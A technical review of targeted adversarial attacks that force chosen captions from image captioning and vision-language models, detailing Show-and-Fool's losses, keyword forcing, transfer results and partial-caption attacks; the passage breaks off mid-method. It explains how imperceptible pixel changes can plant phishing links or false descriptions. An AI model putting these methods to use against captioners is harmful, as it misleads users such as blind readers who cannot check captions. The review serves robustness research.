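# Targeted adversarial attacks on image captioning models

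## What a captioning model does and what it means to force a caption

An image captioning model takes an image and writes a sentence describing it. In a targeted adversarial attack, an attacker alters the image's pixels, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the model writes words the attacker has chosen. *Attacking Visual Language Grounding with Adversarial Examples* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) gives an early example, in which a model captions an altered photograph of a stop sign "A brown teddy bear laying on top of a bed", though any person would still see a stop sign. An untargeted attack aims only to make the caption wrong.

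Forced captions could harm several groups of people. Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues (2014), in *Show and Tell*, gave helping visually impaired people use the web as a reason to build captioners, and a blind reader cannot check a caption against the picture. Social media platforms use captioners to index images, as Parekh (2026) points out in *CaptionFool*, and search engines can too, so a forced caption could cause a picture to be indexed under the wrong words or attach an insult to it. Schlarmann and Hein (2023), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, worry most about honest users who show a model a picture that somebody else has manipulated. The caption might send them to a malicious website or give them false information, and they have little reason to doubt it because the picture looks normal.

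### From pixels to a sentence

A typical captioning model has two parts. The image encoder turns pixels into feature vectors, which are lists of numbers that summarise the image's content, and the decoder writes the caption from those vectors. Vinyals and colleagues borrowed this design from machine translation, where one network encoded a sentence and another wrote its translation. They replaced the first network with a convolutional neural network (CNN), a standard type of image-recognition network, which they had trained to classify images. Its last hidden layer supplied a single feature vector. Their decoder was an LSTM, a recurrent neural network (RNN) that takes in one word at a time and carries a memory forward. The decoder received the image once, before the first word. Feeding the image in again at every step made results worse, because the network could overfit to noise in the image.

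Later models kept the two parts but changed how they were built. Show, Attend and Tell, which the survey *Image Captioning based on Deep Learning Methods* (2019) treats as an extension of Show and Tell, uses one vector for each region of the image, so the decoder can weigh the regions differently for each word. BLIP, the captioner that Parekh attacks, uses transformers, which are networks built on this kind of weighing, for both parts. Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues (2022) connected an image encoder to an existing large language model in *Flamingo*. They froze both, condensed the image features into 64 vectors and trained new layers that feed these vectors into the language model. LLaVA, another vision-language model, places its image features directly among the language model's text inputs. Its encoder is CLIP, which was trained to match pictures with their descriptions. In all these designs,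 a change to the pixels can affect the words only through the feature vectors.

The decoder does not choose among finished sentences. At each step it assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary, given the image and the words so far, and the probability of a whole caption is the product of these:

p(caption | image) = p(w₁ | image) × p(w₂ | w₁, image) × … × p(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁, image)

The last "word" is a marker that ends the sentence. Training adjusts the model to make this product high for human-written captions. Flamingo uses the same formula with tokens (words or pieces of words) instead of words.

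Producing a caption still requires a rule for picking words. Greedy decoding takes the most probable word at each step. Beam search extends the k most probable partial sentences at each step and keeps the best k of the results. Vinyals and colleagues used k = 20 and found that greedy decoding scored about 2 points lower on BLEU, a score explained below. Alayrac and colleagues used k = 3.

### Why a sentence differs from a label

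To make an image classifier call a dog a cat, an attacker has to get the score for "cat" above all the others. To force a caption, the attacker has to make the target word score highest at every position in the sentence, using a single change to the pixels. There are also far more possible outputs, since a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10³⁶ strings of nine words. Chen and colleagues add that treating each caption as a class would work poorly anyway, because many different sentences describe the same scene.

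Suppose a target caption has nine words, counting the stop marker, and the model assigns each word a probability of 0.9 given the preceding target words. The whole caption then has a probability of 0.9⁹, or about 0.39. Greedy decoding still produces it every time, because no other word can have a probability above 0.1 at any position. Even 0.4 per word is enough if the most likely alternative has 0.3, although the caption's probability is then only about 0.00026.

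Greedy decoding can also miss a target sentence that has a higher probability. With eight words at 0.99 and one at 0.45, the sentence has probability 0.42, higher than in the first case. If another word has probability 0.5 where the target word has 0.45, greedy decoding picks that word instead. Every later word then depends on the wrong one, and the caption may drift away from the target altogether. Greedy decoding therefore produces the target exactly when each target word ranks first given the target words before it, and the probability of the whole sentence is only a rough guide to whether this holds.

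Under beam search, making each target word the most probable at its step may not be enough to force the caption. Suppose the target's two words have probabilities 0.5 and 0.5, and a rival caption's words have 0.4 and 0.9. Greedy decoding produces the target, whose total probability is 0.25, but beam search with a width of two finds the rival, whose total is 0.36. If each target word had probability 0.9, the rival could not win, because it would have to include a word with probability 0.1 or less.

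### The attack as an optimisation over pixels

Write x for the image, δ for the perturbation (the change added to its pixels) and w₁, …, wₙ for the target caption. The attacker looks for a δ that makes the target probable, which is the same as making this loss small:

loss(x + δ) = −[log p(w₁ | x + δ) + … + log p(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁, x + δ)]

The attack minimises the same loss as model training, but it changes the image and keeps the weights fixed. At each iteration the attacker feeds in the perturbed image and the words of the target caption, computes how the loss would respond to a small change in each colour value, and moves all the values slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. After hundreds or thousands of steps, the attacker has the model generate a caption without giving it the target words. This final run tests whether the attack works, because during the optimisation the decoder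 was always given the correct earlier words.

Without some limit on δ, the attacker could paste in a different picture. There are two common ways to set one. Chen and colleagues penalise the total size of the change, measured by the L2 norm. They minimise c · loss(x + δ) + ‖δ‖₂², where ‖δ‖₂² is the sum of the squared changes and the constant c sets how much the target matters relative to the size. Schlarmann and Hein cap the change to each colour value, which is called an L∞ limit. No entry of δ may exceed ε, the perturbation budget, in magnitude. With ε = 1/255, each red, green or blue value can move by at most one step on the 8-bit scale.

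The L2 and L∞ limits allow different changes. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. Moving every one of them by 1/255, on a scale from 0 to 1, gives a change of L2 length 1.52. An attacker could also use that length to turn a single black pixel light grey, which the L∞ limit would not allow. L2 figures also depend on the scale. Chen and colleagues let pixel values run from −1 to 1, so the same change is twice as long as on a 0-to-1 scale.

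Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, call a change of 2/255 completely imperceptible but think a user paying close attention could notice 4/255. Attacks on commercial models often use 16/255, which is much harder to call invisible.

### What the attacker knows

The procedure above needs white-box access, meaning knowledge of the whole model. Anyone has that for an open model.

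With encoder-only access, the attacker knows the image encoder but not the decoder, so they cannot compute the probability of any word. They need a different goal, such as bringing the image's feature vectors close to those of another picture. Cui, Aparcedo and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Large Multimodal Models Against Image Adversarial Attacks*, computed all their perturbations on the encoder alone, partly because attacking an entire large model takes so much computation. Encoder-only access is probably more common than it sounds, because models often share public encoders. LLaVA-1.5 and OpenFlamingo, an open-source version of Flamingo, both use the same public CLIP encoder, so an attacker who has downloaded CLIP already has part of each model.

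An attacker with black-box access can observe only the model's outputs. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, distinguish two approaches for this case. The attacker can query the model many times and use the outputs to estimate which way to change the pixels, which takes a lot of computation. Or the attacker can compute the perturbation on a surrogate model, an open model that stands in for the closed one, and rely on it also working on the closed model.

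### When an attack counts as successful

Researchers use several criteria to judge whether an attack has forced a caption, and these can disagree about the same output. For example, they can disagree when the target caption is "A dog is sleeping on a red sofa", the chosen keywords are *dog*, *sleeping*, *red* and *sofa*, and the attacked model writes "A puppy is napping on a red couch".

| Criterion | Condition for success | Verdict on this output |
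|---|---|---|
| Exact match | The caption equals the target word for word | Failure |
| Containment | The target appears somewhere in the output | Failure |
| All keywords | Every chosen keyword appears | Failure: only *red* does |
| At least one keyword | Any chosen keyword appears | Success |
| Semantic success | A judge finds the output close in meaning to the target | Very likely success |

Even the keyword rows depend on how the matching is done. A literal search finds one of the four keywords, while a language model that accepts synonyms might well find all four. Containment and exact match can also give different results. In an example from Schlarmann and colleagues, the target ended with "I will not answer anymore" and LLaVA added "questions", so the output contained the target but did not match it exactly.

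Chen and colleagues counted an attack aimed at a whole caption as successful only if the output matched the target exactly, and an attack aimed at keywords only if every keyword appeared. Schlarmann and Hein counted an attack as successful if the output contained the target. Li and colleagues attacked commercial models using a target picture instead of a target sentence. They had the victim model caption both the attacked image and the target picture, had a language model rate the similarity of the two captions, and counted any score above 0.3 as a success. They also labelled the target pictures with keywords and checked for them in the attacked images' captions. On GPT-4o, the attack succeeded for 95% of images by the similarity score. The captions contained at least one keyword for 82% of images, more than half of the keywords for 54%, and all of them for 13%.

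The gap persists on current models. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) report that 60% of attacks on GPT-6 Astra were judged successful, but only 20% produced all the keywords. They acknowledge that both measures only approximate whether a response carries the target's meaning. Which measure matters depends on the harm. A paraphrase can still give a false impression of a scene, but a phishing link must be reproduced exactly, so semantic success is worth very little for that purpose.

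Two automatic scores appear alongside these success rates. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002) devised BLEU for machine translation in *Bleu*. It measures the share of the output's word sequences that also occur in a reference sentence, and it penalises outputs that are too short. The common version, BLEU-4, takes the geometric mean of the shares for sequences of one to four words. The puppy caption shares five of its eight single words with the target but no sequence of four, so its BLEU-4 is zero. "A dog is sleeping on a red bus" scores about 0.84. *Microsoft COCO Captions* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2015), which describes the standard captioning dataset and its scoring server, warns that BLEU works poorly on individual sentences because long matches are rare.

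CIDEr compares a caption with several human captions of the same image. It gives more weight to word sequences that are rare across the dataset because, as *CIDEr* (2014) explains, sequences common to all images are likely to be less visually informative. Chen and colleagues scored one human caption against five others and got an average of 0.854 on a variant called CIDEr-D. Later papers usually multiply scores by 100, and good models exceed 100, so the figure is not a percentage. To show what a bad score looks like, Schlarmann and Hein shuffled human captions among images and got about 3. CIDEr suits untargeted attacks, where a low score means a ruined caption, but it cannot measure success when every image has the same target sentence as its reference. Each word sequence in that sentence then occurs for every image, so its rarity weight is log 1, or zero.

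### What "no textual input" means

Researchers often describe captioning as a task in which the model gets only an image and no text. This is literally true of the early captioners. The decoder of Show and Tell, for example, starts from the image and the same start marker every time.

Flamingo-style models and LLaVA receive text along with the image. Flamingo's captioning prompt ends in the word "Output:". When the model gets no example images, Alayrac and colleagues put two sample captions of other pictures before that word, such as "This is a cat wearing sunglasses". Cui and colleagues prompted LLaVA with "Describe this image in a short sentence." These prompts specify what kind of text to write but don't describe the particular image. For these models, "no textual input" means that the text is fixed in advance and would be the same for any image.

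*Break the Visual Perception* (2024) lists captioning prompts such as "Give a brief description of the image" alongside questions such as "Is there a mobile phone in this image?" Unlike the captioning prompt, the question specifies what to look for and limits the answer to yes or no.

The boundary is not perfectly sharp. One captioning prompt in *An Image Is Worth 1000 Lies* (2024) is a request to describe the "characters or subjects" in an image, which suggests that the image contains some. Sample captions can also reveal information about the image. Alayrac and colleagues have a procedure that picks examples by their visual similarity to the new image, so the captions of those examples give some indication of what it probably shows.

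## The first forced captions, 2017 and 2018

The stop sign that became a teddy bear comes from an attack that Chen, Zhang and colleagues introduced in December 2017 in *Show-and-Fool*. In 2018 they published a revised version, *Attacking Visual Language Grounding with Adversarial Examples*, at ACL, a leading computational linguistics conference. In both versions they describe the work as the first on adversarial examples for captioning models. Three months before the first version, Xu, Chen and colleagues had attacked models that answer questions about images, in *Can you fool AI with adversarial examples on a visual Turing test?* (2017). Such models usually choose from a fixed list of frequent answers, perhaps 3,000 of them, so the attack only had to raise one label's score above the rest, as with an image classifier.

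Show-and-Fool needs white-box access. It mainly attacks Show and Tell, and the attacker can target a whole caption or a few keywords.

### Keeping the altered picture valid

Show-and-Fool minimises the L2-penalised objective given earlier, c · loss(x + δ) + ‖δ‖₂², while keeping every value of x + δ between −1 and 1, the lowest and highest values a pixel can take. The form of the objective comes from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016), which used it against image classifiers. The attacker could keep the pixel values within the limits by clipping them after every step, but Carlini and Wagner explain why this can work badly. Many optimisers, including the Adam optimiser that Chen and colleagues use, carry part of each step over into the next, and clipping changes the image without adjusting what is carried over.

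They avoid clipping by changing the variable. For each colour value x they compute y = arctanh(x), and they write the altered value as tanh(y + w). The optimiser then searches over w, which can be any number, because tanh always returns something between −1 and 1:

minimise c · loss(tanh(y + w)) + ‖tanh(y + w) − tanh(y)‖₂²

A mid-grey value has x = 0 and y = 0, so w = 0.5 moves it to 0.46. A light value of x = 0.9 has y = 1.47, and the same w moves it only to 0.96. Even w = 5 would leave it just below 1. Arctanh is infinite at pure black and pure white, so Carlini and Wagner stretched the scale slightly to avoid this.

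The attacker also has to choose the constant c. If c is too small, the caption never reaches the target. If it is too large, the optimiser's first steps move quickly towards the target but do little to keep the change to the image small. Carlini and Wagner found that the smallest c that works is usually the best choice, so Show-and-Fool starts at c = 1 and multiplies by 10 until the model writes the target caption. It then tries the midpoint between a value that failed and a value that worked, such as 5.5 if 1 failed and 10 worked.

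The attack tried five values of c for each image, with 1,000 Adam steps per value. Each value took about 38 seconds on one graphics card, so an image took roughly three minutes. This was a light search compared with Carlini and Wagner's, which tried 20 values with 10,000 steps each. A longer search could probably have forced the same captions with somewhat smaller changes.

### Two losses for a whole sentence

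One of the two losses in Show-and-Fool is the negative log-probability of the target caption. The universal attack that Parekh published in 2026 still minimises a loss of this type for its target sentence.

The other loss uses logits, the raw scores that the decoder gives to all the words in its vocabulary before it converts them into probabilities. At each position, the attacker takes the highest logit among all the other words and subtracts the logit of the target word. The result is positive while some rival is ahead and negative once the target word leads. The loss is the sum over positions of

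max(−κ, highest other logit − target word's logit)

where κ is a confidence margin, set to 1 in the main experiments.

Suppose the target caption for the stop sign picture is "A brown teddy bear laying on top of a bed". The logits below are invented values for the second word, "brown".

| Stage | "brown" | "red" | "large" | Best rival minus "brown" | Loss at this position (κ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
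| Before the attack | 4.5 | 9.0 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Partway through | 7.6 | 7.4 | 6.0 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| At the end | 9.1 | 6.8 | 6.3 | −2.3 | −1 |

Before the attack, "red" leads "brown" by 4.5, so the loss is 4.5. Partway through, "brown" ranks first, but it is only e^0.2, or about 1.2, times as probable as "red". The optimiser keeps widening the lead until it reaches 1, at which point "brown" is about 2.7 times as probable as its closest rival. At the end the lead is 2.3, and the formula returns −1 instead of −2.3. Small changes in the logits no longer alter that figure, so this word stops contributing to the gradient. The optimiser can then work on target words that are still behind and on shrinking the perturbation. If shrinking it brings the lead of "brown" back under 1, the word contributes to the gradient again.

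The printed formula sums over the words of the target but leaves out the end-of-sentence marker, which the log-probability loss includes. Chen and colleagues also derive the margin loss by treating the term that normalises the probabilities as a constant, an error that *Exact Adversarial Attack to Image Captioning via Structured Output Learning* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2019) later pointed out. Neither of these small problems affects how Chen and colleagues count successes, which depends on the caption the model generates. The margin condition also makes sense without the derivation, because the word with the highest logit always has the highest probability.

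Chen and colleagues recommend the margin loss for testing other captioners, especially defended ones. Some defences train a model to give probabilities very close to 0 or 1. The derivative of a probability p with respect to its own logit is p(1 − p), which is then nearly zero, so the attacker gets almost no signal about how to change the image. The margin loss avoids this because its derivative with respect to the target word's logit stays at −1 until the word reaches the margin.

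This argument is weaker than it looks, because the log-probability loss uses the log of the target word's probability p, not p itself. The derivative of −log p with respect to the word's logit is p − 1, which is close to −1 for a very improbable word. The gradient disappears only if p is so small that the computer rounds it to zero. On the undefended Show and Tell model, the log-probability loss did about as well as the margin loss and needed smaller changes to the image.

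### How often the target appeared

Chen and colleagues attacked a trained copy of Show and Tell that used Inception-v3, an image-recognition CNN, as its image encoder. They drew 1,000 images at random from the Microsoft COCO validation set. For each image, the target was the caption that the same model had generated for another randomly chosen validation image. Their published code also gets the target sentence by captioning a second picture, which the user supplies.

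| Target | Success, margin loss | Mean L2 distortion | Success, log-probability loss | Mean L2 distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole caption, exact match | 95.8% | 2.213 | 95.4% | 1.858 |
| One keyword | 97.1% | 1.589 | 99.2% | 1.311 |
| Two keywords | 97.5% | 2.363 | 96.9% | 2.023 |
| Three keywords | 96.0% | 2.626 | 95.7% | 2.120 |

The distortions are averages over the successful attacks. The difference between 95.8% and 95.4% is four images, too few to show which loss is stronger. The more interesting difference is in distortion, which was lower for the log-probability loss in all four rows.

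A distortion of 2.213 is very small. Inception-v3 takes 299-by-299-pixel images, which have 268,203 colour values. A distortion of that length, spread evenly over these values, would change each one by 0.0043 on the scale from −1 to 1, or about half of one 8-bit step.

Saving an image can distort changes this small, because ordinary image files store pixel values in whole steps. Carlini and Wagner rounded their altered images to whole steps before counting successes, and they warn that rounding matters when the changes are small. The description of Show-and-Fool doesn't include rounding. Some of its 958 forced captions might therefore fail once the images are saved, although an attacker could probably fix most of them with a slightly larger change.

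Show-and-Fool's success rate depends a good deal on its search over c, which sets the trade-off between caption and distortion. When Xu, Wu and colleagues reran the attack with c fixed, it forced 66% of the captions with the margin loss and 52% with a simpler logit loss.

The 42 failed attacks produced captions close to the target wording. With c = 10, these captions had a BLEU-4 score of 0.415 against the target. Raising c to 10,000 increased the mean distortion from 3.4 to 23.3, but the score rose only to 0.417. Allowing more visible changes would therefore probably not have made these attacks succeed. It seems more likely that the optimiser got stuck close to the target.

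The 2017 version also includes an untargeted attack, which reverses the margin loss so that each word of the original caption no longer ranks first. With c = 1, the attack cut BLEU-4 against the original captions to 0.100 at a distortion of 1.679, and with c = 10, to 0.043 at 3.845. Vinyals and colleagues report a BLEU-4 of 0.046 for random captions on the same dataset, though measured against human captions. So forcing one exact sentence took no more distortion than making the caption unrelated to the picture, but Chen and colleagues didn't look for the smallest workable c in the untargeted case.

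### Why the model's own captions are easy targets

Chen and colleagues chose generated captions as targets because a captioner can only write the kinds of sentences it learned in training. If its training data had no sentences in the passive voice, they argue, it won't produce one for any picture. They compare their choice to the usual practice of leaving out images that a classifier already gets wrong. This is reasonable for testing whether small changes to a picture can control the caption, but it also excludes the hard cases.

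When the target is a caption the model already produces for another picture, the attacker knows that the decoder can produce it from that picture's features. The attacker only needs to find pixel changes that lead to features with the same effect. If the attacker makes up a sentence instead, the decoder might not be able to produce it from any features.

The earlier words in a target caption also make the later ones easier to force. Once the decoder has produced "A brown teddy", the next word will almost certainly be "bear", whatever the picture shows. The words in "on top of a" are similarly predictable. The attack has to force a few words, such as "brown" instead of "red", and the word patterns the decoder learned in training supply much of the rest. These patterns are strong in Show and Tell. Vinyals and colleagues found that its best caption for an image was a sentence from the training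 set 80% of the time, so most of the targets in Show-and-Fool were probably sentences the decoder had been trained on.

The 95.8% success rate therefore applies to ordinary photo captions. Forcing an insult, a warning or a web address is harder. The model's vocabulary may lack the necessary words, because Vinyals and colleagues kept only words that occurred at least five times in the training captions. Ordinary words in an unusual arrangement can also fail. Xu, Wu and colleagues later had no success with passive sentences on Show and Tell.

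### Forcing keywords

An attacker may want only a few words, such as "dog" and "frisbee", in the caption and not care about the rest of the sentence. Many captions would do, but the caption loss requires the position of each target word and the words before it, and the attacker no longer knows either.

To handle keyword position, Chen and colleagues compute each keyword's margin term at every position in the caption and keep only the smallest. If "dog" scores 7, 3, 6 and 5 below the top word at four positions, its loss is 3, and the optimiser works on the second position, where "dog" is closest to ranking first. With several keywords, they add these minima.

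The missing earlier words are harder to replace, because the decoder's scores at each position depend on the words before it. The attack starts by using the model's caption for the unaltered image as the earlier words. Every five optimisation steps, it replaces them with the model's new caption for the altered image. Over 1,000 steps, the caption gradually changes into one that contains the keywords.

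Two or more keywords can compete for the same position in the caption, which Chen and colleagues call "keyword collision". Suppose that at the second position "dog" has a logit of 8.0, "cat" has 7.9, and every other word is far behind. The margin term is −0.1 for "dog" and 0.1 for "cat", so the total is zero. That is much lower than at the start of the attack, but the caption can begin only "A dog" or "A cat", so one keyword is still missing from that position. Breaking the tie doesn't reduce the total either. If "dog" moves further ahead, its own term falls and the term for "cat" rises by the same amount, so the total stays at zero until the lead reaches 1 and then rises.

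To keep keywords from competing for the same position, Chen and colleagues add a gate to the formula. Whenever one keyword ranks first at a position, the gate replaces the other keywords' terms there with a very large number. If "dog" ranks first at one position, the minimum for "cat" falls at another, perhaps the fifth, and the optimiser works on it there. The log-probability version looks for the position where each keyword is most probable, so its gate sets the other keywords' probabilities to zero instead. With the keywords "dog", "cat" and "frisbee", the attack made the model caption a photograph of a cake "A dog and a cat are playing with a frisbee" at a distortion of 1.284.

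The success rates for one, two and three keywords were 97.1%, 97.5% and 96.0%. Chen and colleagues present this as an improvement on the caption attack, but for three keywords the gain is two images in a thousand. Forcing two or three keywords also took more distortion than forcing an entire sentence, with averages of 2.363 and 2.626 compared with 2.213. Keywords were apparently harder to optimise for, even though they constrain the caption less, probably because the sentence around them kept changing. An attacker who wants three words in a caption may do better to choose a plausible sentence that contains them and force that sentence.

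The keywords, too, came from captions that the model had written for other images. Chen and colleagues kept only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, which gave sets such as "tub", "bathroom" and "sink". Such words belong in one scene and the decoder has often written them together, so three unrelated words would be a harder test. When an attack using three keywords failed, the caption usually still contained some of them, about 1.5 on average at the larger values of c.

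### Attacking only the classifier

A captioner like Show and Tell starts from an image-recognition network, and good attacks on such networks already existed in 2017. The 2018 version of the paper tests whether fooling the network is enough to change the caption. If it were, there would be little need for a special attack.

Chen and colleagues took 800 images that Inception-v3 classified correctly from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. They assigned each image a random wrong label that shared at least one word with Show and Tell's vocabulary. Then they attacked the classifier alone, using Carlini and Wagner's method and the iterative fast gradient sign method (I-FGSM), which repeatedly changes every colour value by a small fixed amount in whichever direction makes the wrong label more likely. Both attacks made the classifier give the assigned label every time. They then gave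 the same altered images to Show and Tell.

They judged the captions by a much looser rule than exact match. A caption counted as a success if it contained any word from the target label or from the broader categories up to five levels above it. For "broccoli", these include "vegetable" and "food". Even so, Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded in only 22.4% of cases, with a mean distortion of 2.870, and I-FGSM in 34.5%, with a mean distortion of 15.596.

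The true effect may be even smaller. One of the categories above broccoli includes the terms "green goods" and "garden truck", an old name for market vegetables. Chen and colleagues seem to have split such terms into single words, since they list "cruciferous" on its own. If so, a caption about a green truck would have counted as a success for broccoli. They also don't report how often the captions of unaltered images would have passed.

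The attack probably failed because fooling a classifier requires so little change to the feature vector. The classifier computes each label's score as a weighted sum of the features, so an attacker can give "broccoli" the highest score by moving them in one suitable direction. The rest of the vector can still describe, say, a man on a street, and the decoder uses all of it. The captioner's training may also have contributed, since training can alter the weights of the image encoder, as Chen and colleagues mention when they compare two captioners. If that happened here, the encoder inside Show and Tell differed somewhat from the classifier they had attacked, and part of the failure came from transferring the attack between two networks.

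They conclude that captioning models are inherently more challenging to attack than classifiers. The experiment supports only the narrower claim that an attack on the label doesn't carry over well to the caption. When the attacker had access to the whole captioner, forcing an exact sentence took less distortion on average than Carlini and Wagner's images had, although the two experiments used different pictures. The result also doesn't rule out attacks on the image encoder, since an attacker can try to match the full feature vector of another picture instead of a label, as in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026).

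### Does a forced caption transfer to another model?

Chen and colleagues say that their adversarial images can be made "highly transferable", meaning that an image made for one captioner also misleads another. Their main test used Show, Attend and Tell, which weighs regions of the image separately for each word. They ran the caption attack on Show and Tell for 1,000 images, kept the altered images that produced the exact target caption, and had Show, Attend and Tell caption them. They counted an image as transferable if the second model wrote a similar sentence, even if it wasn't an exact match.

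The transfer experiments used larger values of c and the margin κ to encourage transfer. On Show and Tell, a margin of 1 makes each target word 2.7 times as probable as the next most probable word. A margin of 10 makes it about 22,000 times as probable, so it should keep some of that advantage on a different model. The table gives BLEU-4 scores for the captions that Show, Attend and Tell generated for the altered images.

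| κ and c | BLEU-4 with its own caption of the clean image | BLEU-4 with the target | Mean L2 distortion | If spread evenly, in 8-bit steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 10 | 0.203 | 0.109 | 3.268 | 0.8 |
| 1 and 1,000 | 0.077 | 0.198 | 4.474 | 1.1 |
| 5 and 1,000 | 0.068 | 0.240 | 10.952 | 2.7 |
| 10 and 1,000 | 0.066 | 0.245 | 21.778 | 5.4 |

When the two models captioned the same unaltered images, their captions had a BLEU-4 of only 0.352 with each other. Chen and colleagues take this as a ceiling for the score with the target. They call the best score, 0.245, close to that ceiling and conclude that the remaining gap is mostly due to the difference between the models.

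That reading is generous, since 0.245 is only 70% of 0.352. On BLEU-1, which counts single words, the score is 0.534 with the target against 0.649 between the models, or 82%. However, unrelated captions also share words such as "a" and "on", which raises BLEU-1 more than BLEU-4. The scores with the clean image's caption, 0.339 on BLEU-1 and 0.066 on BLEU-4, show roughly what unrelated sentences get. Measured from there, the transferred captions cover 63% of the distance to the score between the models, which is the most one could hope for, on both BLEU-1 and BLEU-4. The paper's two other scores, ROUGE and METEOR, give 65% and 64%.

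These are averages, and Chen and colleagues don't report how many individual images transferred. An average of 0.245 could come from many captions that somewhat resemble the target, or from a mix of close matches and complete misses. The examples they give are close to the target. They altered a picture of a bathroom so that Show and Tell wrote "A man riding a wave on top of a surfboard", and Show, Attend and Tell wrote "A man on a surfboard in the air." In another example, the target "A cat laying in a sink in a bathroom" became "A cat is sitting in a bathroom sink". Most people would accept both as semantic successes, though neither is an exact match.

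The best transfer result also needed nearly ten times the distortion of the ordinary caption attack. Its average change of more than five 8-bit steps exceeds the 4/255 that Schlarmann and colleagues think an attentive viewer could notice, though Chen and colleagues consider it acceptable. At a distortion of 3.268, the setting in the table closest to the ordinary attack, the second model's captions were still more like the original than the target. Most of the improvement came by a distortion of 10.952, and nearly doubling that to 21.778 raised BLEU-4 with the target by only 0.005. The margin seems to have helped too, since the log-probability loss, which has none, reached a BLEU-4 of only 0.207 at a distortion of 10.88.

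The two captioners are also similar, since both use Inception-v3 and were trained on the same Microsoft COCO data, although their encoders have different weights. The experiment is good evidence that the meaning of a forced caption often transfers between two similar models when the attacker accepts a much larger change to the image. "Highly transferable" is too strong for anything beyond that, and certainly for exact captions or for changes as small as those in the main experiment.

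The 2018 version adds a third captioner, NeuralTalk2, at a distortion of 38.01, equivalent to more than nine 8-bit steps per colour value. Chen and colleagues report a BLEU-4 of 0.440 "between the original and transferred adversarial captions". By "original" they presumably mean the captions forced on Show and Tell, since they say that the images fooled NeuralTalk2. In that case, the transfer worked very well. But in their table for Show, Attend and Tell, "original" refers to the captions of the clean images. If it has the same meaning here, NeuralTalk2 largely went on describing the real picture.

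## Forcing words at chosen positions, 2019 and 2020

Show-and-Fool could force a captioning model to produce a whole sentence, or a few keywords at any position. In 2019, Xu and colleagues introduced an attack that forces only some of the words in a sentence, but at fixed positions. The attacker writes a sentence with gaps, such as "A bird is _ over a _ of water", and the model has to produce the given words at exactly those positions but can put anything in the gaps. When Xu and colleagues used this target on a photograph of a double-decker bus, the model Show, Attend and Tell wrote "A bird is sitting over a truck of water", which counts as a full success because every given word is in the right position.

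A target caption with gaps is called a partial caption. A full caption is the special case with no gaps, so one method covers both, whereas Show-and-Fool needed separate losses for captions and keywords. An attacker will rarely care whether a word comes fifth or sixth, so partial captions have limited practical use. They are more useful for studying how a decoder carries the image's influence from one word to the next.

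### Adding up the possible sentences

With two gaps and a vocabulary of 10,000 words, 100 million different sentences fit the target. The probability that the model produces the fixed words is the sum of the probabilities of all these sentences:

P(fixed words | x + δ) = Σ P(fixed words, free words | x + δ)

The sum runs over every way of filling the gaps. Statisticians call the result the marginal likelihood of the fixed words.

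The invented numbers below show how this works for the first gap, supposing that only three words can fill it.

| Word in the gap | Probability after "A bird is" | Probability that "over" comes next | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| flying | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| sitting | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.003 |
| standing | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.002 |

The products add up to 0.455, the probability of getting "over" in the right place, whichever word fills the gap. The rest of the sentence can't be handled separately, because the probability of each later word depends on everything before it, including the word in the gap.

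The attacker maximises

log P(fixed words | x + δ) − λ‖δ‖₂²

where λ sets how heavily the attack penalises changes to the image. Dividing Show-and-Fool's objective by its constant c gives the same form, so λ corresponds to 1/c.

A high marginal likelihood for the fixed words doesn't guarantee that the decoder will write them. Suppose "sitting" has probability 0.4 and "on" follows it with probability 0.9, while "flying" and "soaring" have probability 0.3 each and "over" follows either with probability 0.9. The fixed word "over" then has a marginal probability of at least 0.54, but the decoder writes "sitting on" because it is the most likely continuation, at 0.36.

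### Generalised expectation maximisation

The logarithm of a sum over millions of sentences is hard to optimise directly. Xu and colleagues use generalised expectation maximisation (GEM), a standard method for problems with hidden parts. It keeps a set of weights q, which estimate how likely each word is to fill each gap, and it treats the gaps as independent of one another. For any choice of weights,

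log P(fixed words) ≥ Σ q(free words) × log [P(fixed words, free words) / q(free words)]

The two sides are equal when q matches the true probabilities of the fillings, given the fixed words and the image. The attack alternates between improving the weights and improving the image.

In the E step, the attack keeps the image fixed and updates the weights from left to right. The weights for the first gap are the decoder's own probabilities after "A bird is". For each later gap, the attack averages each candidate word's log-probability over the fillings of the earlier gaps, then exponentiates the averages and rescales them to sum to one.

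In the M step, the weights stay as they are and the Adam optimiser changes the pixels to increase

Σ q(free words) × log P(fixed words, free words | x + δ) − λ‖δ‖₂²

The method is called "generalised" because this step only has to improve the objective, not maximise it. The attack repeats the two steps up to 50 times.

The M step still sums over all the fillings. Most fillings have weights close to zero, so Xu and colleagues keep only the three most likely words for each gap. This leaves nine sentences for two gaps and 27 for three.

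A weakness of the E step, at least in the formula that Xu and colleagues print, is that it uses only the words to the left of a gap and ignores how well the fixed words to the right fit. In the table above, "flying" gets a weight of 0.5, although it accounts for 99% of the cases in which "over" follows. The M step then averages the log-probability of "over" across all three words and gets −2.36, which corresponds to a probability of only 0.095. Nearly all of that penalty comes from "sitting" and "standing". The decoder would already write "flying over", but the optimiser still tries to make "over" likely after two words that the decoder won't output.

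### A margin over rival captions

The other algorithm is a latent structural support vector machine (SVM). An ordinary SVM separates right answers from wrong ones by a margin. The structural version does this for answers made of linked parts, such as sentences, and the latent version allows some of those parts to be unknown. Xu and colleagues minimise

λ‖δ‖₂² + max [log P(rival) + ζ × wrong words in rival] − max log P(fixed words, free words)

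The first maximum is over all possible captions, and the second is over the ways of filling the gaps. "Wrong words" is the number of fixed positions where a caption differs from the target. The constant ζ is 1 in the main experiments.

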